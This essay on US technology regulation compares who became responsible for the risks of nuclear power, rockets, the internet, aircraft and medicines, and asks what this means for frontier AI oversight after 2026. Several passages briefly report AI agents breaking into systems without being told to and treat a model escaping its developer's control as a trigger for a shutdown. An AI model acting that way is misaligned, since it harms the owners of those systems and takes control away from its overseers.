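Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, and describes plans to question AI companies about how they disclosed incidents. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus to find out quickly what went wrong after an AI failure and tell Congress.

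Some Democrats want a special committee on AI, but several incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Congress once had a single joint committee for atomic energy. If the committee leaders succeed, Congress will divide its supervision of AI companies by use, with the companies answering to the commerce committees on one subject and the armed services committees on another.

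Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors. Her version would override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author had not accepted the changes by December.

Anthropic has sent Congress its own draft AI safety bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), large developers would have to test their models, accept regular outside evaluation and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt a model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

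The bill would give AI something close to a single risk owner, but that owner could order a stop only in narrow circumstances. The danger would have to be foreseeable and near, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. None of the incidents that companies have disclosed comes near those figures. The bill would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but it would also override some stricter state laws. Anthropic has more reason than most companies to want that protection.

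Trump could veto any of these bills. Even with every Democrat in favour, an override would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks mandatory incident reports to Congress might attract that many Republicans, while a strong general law probably would not.

### Changing the builder or the supervisor

Clayton wants private companies to keep building AI and to be held responsible for their products. He said that if a company's AI hacks a website, "you are responsible", and he rejected the excuse that the system had acted on its own. The best argument for this approach is that a company knows its own models better than any official and can repair them fastest. Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, points to how that agency and the Federal Reserve supervise financial risk. Banks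 manage their own risks, but Federal Reserve examiners can demand their records and order changes. Congress would need to give AI supervisors similar powers.

The proposal assumes that companies will build frontier models. If the Pentagon or the NSA trained one itself, that agency's own leaders would be among the officials on Clayton's Force. Only Congress, outside the executive branch, would have the right to inspect the model.

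Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has long defended what he calls permissionless innovation, argued against state control in June 2026. The case against state control has grown stronger since. A government that controls AI can use that control against its critics, and Judge Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them. Licences also tend to favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers. On this view, the government should punish actual harm under ordinary law and leave people free to build.

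That position protects against an unaccountable state builder in the simplest way, by keeping the state from building at all. It helps less with models that the government has already adapted for secret work, because their users cannot easily sue and outsiders may never learn of a failure. It also relies on ordinary law to deal with private failures, and the computer crime statute does not fit an agent that breaks into a system without being told to.

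Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, took the opposite side in Zeteo in October 2026 and called for public ownership. The summer's incidents provide the strongest argument for it. The companies decided which tests to run, how closely to watch them and when to tell anyone, while competing for customers and investors. A public owner could stop training without losing its market. Like any state builder, it would also have inside access and face yearly budget hearings.

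Public ownership would be enormously expensive. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and a new public laboratory would have to compete with companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. It is also unclear who would inspect a laboratory the government owned. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the Green Run stayed secret for decades. A public AI laboratory with military customers would have similar reasons to hide its failures.

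A public authority could be kept further from the military. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 as a government-owned corporation with its own board. It sells electricity to about ten million people and funds itself from those sales instead of annual appropriations. An AI authority could similarly sell computing and models to hospitals, universities and businesses, in competition with private companies.

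The TVA also has an outside regulator for its nuclear reactors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects them as it does any private company's. When the TVA shut down all its working reactors in 1985 because of safety problems, it needed the commission's approval to restart them, and one stayed closed until 2007. An AI authority would have no such regulator unless Congress created one. Its board might also soon lose its independence. In 2025 President Trump dismissed enough of the TVA's directors to leave its board without a quorum.

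## Does the builder decide the owner? The cases compared

The same agency regulates the TVA's reactors and private ones, so for nuclear power the builder no longer matters. The table below compares the nine technologies described so far with two older ones, aircraft and medicines. Firms built both, but Congress still made one agency responsible for each. The fourth column gives the date of the first federal law on each technology's dangers, or notes that officials relied on an older law.

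| Technology | Builder | First large buyer | Civilian market when the first law came | Physical choke point | Disaster before the law | Resulting owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | The Army and the AEC, joined by firms from 1954 | The state | None (1946) | Enriched uranium and plutonium | The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki | The AEC, then the NRC |
| Space launch | Contractors for the state, joined by firms from 1982 | The armed forces and NASA | Very small (1984) | Launch sites | None | The Transportation Department, now through the FAA |
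| Internet | Federal agencies and universities, then firms from 1995 | Federal agencies and universities | Congress passed no general security law | Cables and exchange points | The Morris worm of 1988 | None |
| Computers and chips | Firms, partly with public money | The armed forces and NASA | Large (1965, for federal computers only) | Chip factories | None | None |
| Genetic engineering | Universities with public grants, then firms | Drug companies | Small (older laws, from 1986) | DNA suppliers, in part | None | Divided among three agencies |
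| Strong encryption | The NSA, then universities and firms | The state, then banks | Small (older export law) | None | None | None |
| Social media | Firms | Advertisers | Small (1996) | None | None | Divided among agencies, states and courts |
| Consumer drones | Firms | The public | Small (older aviation law) | None | None | The FAA for collisions, divided for misuse |
| Frontier AI | Firms | Businesses and the public | Congress has passed no general law | Advanced chips, in part | None on a comparable scale | None |
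| Aircraft | Inventors and firms | Armies | Small (1926) | None | A Navy airship in 1925 and many small crashes | The Commerce Department, now the FAA |
| Medicines | Firms | Patients | Large (1906, and again in 1938) | None | More than 100 deaths in 1937 | The FDA |

### When firms took over from the state

Nuclear power, space launch and the internet are the most useful cases because in each, firms took over work the state had done while the technology stayed much the same. If private building alone left a risk without an owner, the risks in all three cases should have lost their owners after firms took over.

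None of the three technologies permanently lost an owner for its risks when private companies came in. A single agency was responsible for nuclear power both before and after companies entered. Launch had a gap of about two years, until Congress put one office in charge of private rockets. The internet had no such owner in 1988, when federal money paid for the backbones, or after 1995.

The internet therefore counts against the idea that a state builder always becomes responsible for the dangers, and the other two cases count against the idea that private building prevents a single owner of the risks. A weaker claim would be that building a technology gives officials legal powers they can keep when firms arrive. That fits nuclear power, where the AEC could forbid private reactors under the Act of 1946, and the internet, where the National Science Foundation's only powers were the conditions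 on its grants. It doesn't fit launch, because NASA passed on no powers and Congress gave responsibility for the dangers to a department that had never built a rocket.

The cases differ in more than who built the technology, so it is hard to isolate the builder's effect. A power station near a city poses different dangers from a remote plutonium works, and the internet of 1995 was about to gain millions of users from outside research laboratories.

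### Aircraft: an industry that wanted a regulator

Orville and Wilbur Wright built their first aeroplane in a home workshop in Ohio and flew it in 1903. Cronin (2020), in *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, puts the cost at under $1,000 and notes that no government programme was involved. Armies became the first large customers during the First World War. After the war, anyone in the United States could buy a surplus military plane and sell rides in it without a federal licence.

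In 1925 Congress let the Post Office pay private companies to carry airmail. According to the Coolidge Foundation, this drew big business into aviation and made some federal regulation inevitable. Investors needed passengers, and a careless competitor's crash could scare away everyone's customers. That September a Navy airship broke up over Ohio, killing 14 people and adding to a public quarrel about how the government managed aviation. President Calvin Coolidge appointed a board led by the banker Dwight Morrow. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)* reports that the board recommended that the federal government license pilots and inspect aircraft, and that civil aviation stay separate from the armed forces.

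Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926. The Act required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft as fit to fly and investigate accidents. The government would also set up and run the airways and their navigation aids, so the companies received a valuable service along with the rules. According to the FAA's *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation*, pressure for the law came from people who wanted to start commercial airlines. William MacCracken, a lawyer and former Army pilot who had campaigned for federal safety rules, helped write the Act and became the first official in charge of carrying it out.

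The new regulator had a familiar conflict of interest, because it had to promote aviation and also investigate accidents that its own equipment might have caused. In 1935 an airliner crashed in Missouri and killed Senator Bronson Cutting. The Commerce Department's investigators blamed the airline, but a Senate committee blamed the department. Congress moved aviation safety to a new, independent authority in 1938.

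### Medicines: a bill, an agency and a poisonous drug

The agency regulating medicines existed long before it had enough power. A 1906 law banned adulterated and falsely labelled drugs but did not require companies to test drugs before selling them. FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's own history, describes a collection of dangerous or useless products that officials assembled in the 1930s to persuade Congress to act. All of them were legal, including a tonic containing radium and an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman. A bill to replace the law still spent five years in Congress.

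In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to make sulfanilamide, a new drug for infections, into a liquid that children would take. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour and appearance but did not test its safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the search and recovered most of the 240 gallons the company had made. Patients had drunk just under six gallons. The agency could seize the product only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, when it had none.

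President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. The act required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. It also let the agency inspect factories and ask courts for injunctions. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* says the law changed the FDA from a policing agency that mainly confiscated bad drugs to one that evaluated new ones.

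The deaths led Congress to pass a bill that had stalled. Ballentine (1981) writes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the people who had fought over the bill had settled most of their differences by 1937, but Congress was not moving. Without the deaths, Congress might still have passed a law eventually, perhaps a weaker one. In 1962 it again acted on a stalled drug bill after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe.

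### Six other explanations

Physical choke points explain strong regulation best for nuclear energy and worst for medicines. The FDA became a strong regulator even though anyone with a vat and chemicals could make a drug.

In Vermeer's table of four technologies, only nuclear technology combines serious risks, military uses, a high cost of entry and controllable assets. He judges that the internet had controllable assets but no serious risks at the start, that encryption had serious risks but no controllable assets, and that genetic engineering had both at the time of the Asilomar conference. Three of the four therefore had controllable assets, but only nuclear technology got a single owner.

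Nuclear technology is also the only one of Vermeer's four where the barriers to entry stayed high throughout, but this stops looking like a better explanation once one adds the Wright brothers' workshop and Massengill's elixir. Vermeer made the table to ask which older arrangements might suit AI, so he does not claim it predicts who becomes responsible.

The advanced chip is AI's closest equivalent to uranium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that it is a poor substitute, because smugglers have taken restricted chips to China and people can copy a finished model indefinitely. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that nuclear facilities are easy to observe and have few other uses, whereas military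 and civilian AI are often identical. Both points are stronger objections to controlling how people use AI than to supervising the few companies that train the largest models, because that training requires data centres that are hard to hide.

The idea that a visible disaster gives a risk its owner fits medicines best and space launch worst, since no private rocket had hurt anyone when Congress acted in 1984. Disasters also don't reliably produce an owner. After the Morris worm, the government got only a small response team with no authority over anybody. According to a *Foreign Affairs* article that Minval Politika published in Russian, the AI break-ins of 2026 are unlikely to keep politicians interested for long, because they were remote from most people's lives and did little damage. The elixir was different in both respects. It also came when Congress already had a bill and the FDA already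 had inspectors, which may matter as much as the number of deaths.

Perhaps governments take charge of risks they would have to pay for. Space launch is the best evidence for this, because the space treaties made the United States liable for private rockets in the 1970s, before any American company had launched one. Aircraft are the strongest evidence against it, since Congress set up a regulator in 1926 even though the government owed nothing to the victims of private crashes. Nuclear power doesn't support it either. Congress did promise to cover part of the damage from private reactors, but only in 1957, three years after it had given the AEC the power to license them.

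The existence of an agency with a suitable mission best explains how drone collisions were handled, since the FAA was already there. This explanation works worst for nuclear energy, where Congress had to create an agency and gave it more power than any of the others. There can also be too many existing agencies, as there were for genetic engineering.

The industry's own wishes mattered most in the regulation of aircraft. They also help explain the regulation of launch, where companies wanted to deal with one office instead of about 20. Medicines are the clear exception, because makers of patent medicines fought the new law for years. An industry can also want rules and fail to get them, as the large DNA suppliers have so far. Companies usually ask for a regulator that makes customers less afraid or replaces several sets of rules with one. Social media companies had little reason to ask, because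 they already had plenty of customers and, until recently, section 230 protected them from most lawsuits.

The First Amendment explains the social media case best. It doesn't explain drones, where nobody's speech is at stake and Congress still divided the power to stop misuse. Encryption falls in between. Vermeer writes that free-speech protections cast doubt on the legal basis for controlling the spread of cryptographic knowledge, and he thinks governments could have similar trouble with AI models that developers publish for anyone to download. That difficulty would not prevent an agency from inspecting a company's laboratory or requiring it to report accidents.

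None of the six explains all four technologies that ended up with a single owner. The size of the civilian market explains them somewhat better. Congress acted on nuclear energy, launch and aircraft when there was little or no private business to disrupt, and it strengthened the law on medicines, which had a large market, only after the deaths of 1937. But a small market did not guarantee that Congress would act. There was almost no biotechnology industry in 1977 and no Facebook in 1996, and Congress considered both fields and chose not to create a regulator.

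Timing may also explain much of the apparent effect of who built a technology. When the state builds something first, there is usually no private industry yet, so any law comes early and meets less resistance. A government that legislated equally early for a privately built technology might get the same result, as happened with aircraft.

### What scholars make of the comparisons

Cronin, who teaches international security, sorts technologies by how open they are. In closed innovation, governments fund expensive, rare systems and restrict who may work on them through secrecy and clearances. In open innovation, companies sell cheap products that ordinary people can modify and combine. She contrasts the Manhattan Project with AI research at Microsoft, Google and other companies. She thinks the late nineteenth century is a better guide to the present than the Cold War, because private inventors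 of that era developed dynamite, radio and the aeroplane, which all changed warfare.

She dates the latest change to 1993, when the Clinton administration deliberately opened government-funded information technology to commercial development. That date is late for some of the technology, since private customers were already buying most American chips by 1967. Her categories also fit frontier AI less neatly than they did in 2020. Anyone can use the models, as in her open periods, but only a few companies can afford to train them, which is closer to what she describes as closed innovation.

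Openness doesn't determine who becomes responsible for a technology's risks either. Aircraft and radio are two of Cronin's main examples of open technologies. Aircraft had a federal regulator within 23 years of the first flight, and in 1927 Congress set up a single commission to license radio stations because their signals were interfering with one another. Cronin thinks it is too late to bring most digital innovation back into government and calls for regulating particular dangers, for example through security standards for devices connected to the internet.

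Much recent writing on AI starts from nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works often note that states controlled nuclear technology early on, while private industry dominates AI, as a reason why nuclear institutions may not transfer to AI. Other reasons include the difficulty of inspecting software and the lack of agreement about AI's risks.

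Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful even if AI does not resemble a bomb. It supplies concepts such as deterrence and warnings about what failed. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once made similar ones. After the war, for example, American officials proposed that an international body should control all dangerous nuclear activities.

Some of the 43 works are about domestic safety rules, where who built the technology matters less than critics suggest. Several propose a single outside body to oversee AI. One recommends "affirmative safety", which would require developers to show in advance that their risks are below a set limit, and uses nuclear regulation as its model. The drug law of 1938 had already put a similar burden of proof on private manufacturers, 16 years before a private company could own a power reactor. Critics who reject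 the nuclear precedent because the state built the bomb would therefore need a separate reason to reject the drug precedent.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) says he thinks nuclear comparisons are steering American policy off course. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks the government needs time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI.

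She does find one part of the analogy useful. A president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might harm millions of people, though that harm would come later, when other people misused the model. Her comparison is also a reminder that a state owner may lack outside checks. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, but that power remains in place.

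Others reject the comparison because of who the builder was. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the bomb and AI "polar opposites", since the government started and oversaw the whole atomic project and then controlled the technology. That describes the 1940s well, but it doesn't show that the government's control depended on having built the technology itself. The historian Adam Tooze raises a different problem in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, warning that people tend to choose analogies with reassuring endings, such as a nuclear arms race that governments managed to contain.

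### Eleven American cases

The state was building three of the 11 technologies when their dangers first became serious. Two of those three, nuclear energy and launch, got a single owner, but the internet did not. Among the other eight, only aircraft and medicines got one. This difference could be due to chance, because three technologies picked at random from the 11 would include at least two of the four with a single owner about 28 percent of the time (46 of the 165 possible picks).

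The figure is also sensitive to single judgments. If we treat the internet as built by universities and companies, the count becomes two out of two against two out of nine, and the probability falls to 11 percent. Adding radio as a privately built technology with one regulator would raise it again. Whether an agency counts as an owner is also debatable. The table counts the AEC as an owner although it left the uranium miners unprotected, but it doesn't count the FAA as the owner for drones because the FAA covers only one of their dangers.

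These technologies are also not a random sample. Vermeer chose his four mainly because influential people had already proposed them as models for AI, and most of the others are well known because something went wrong or nearly did. Technologies that caused no trouble, or that an agency handled without difficulty, are less likely to be listed. Some of the cases also influenced others. Congress borrowed from the reactor insurance scheme when it wrote the one for rockets, and drones came under the FAA only because of what Congress did about aircraft in 1926.

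All 11 histories are American, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of private building from the effects of Congress's habits or strong American free-speech law. The European Union put one body in charge of the largest social media platforms, although private companies, most of them American, had built them.
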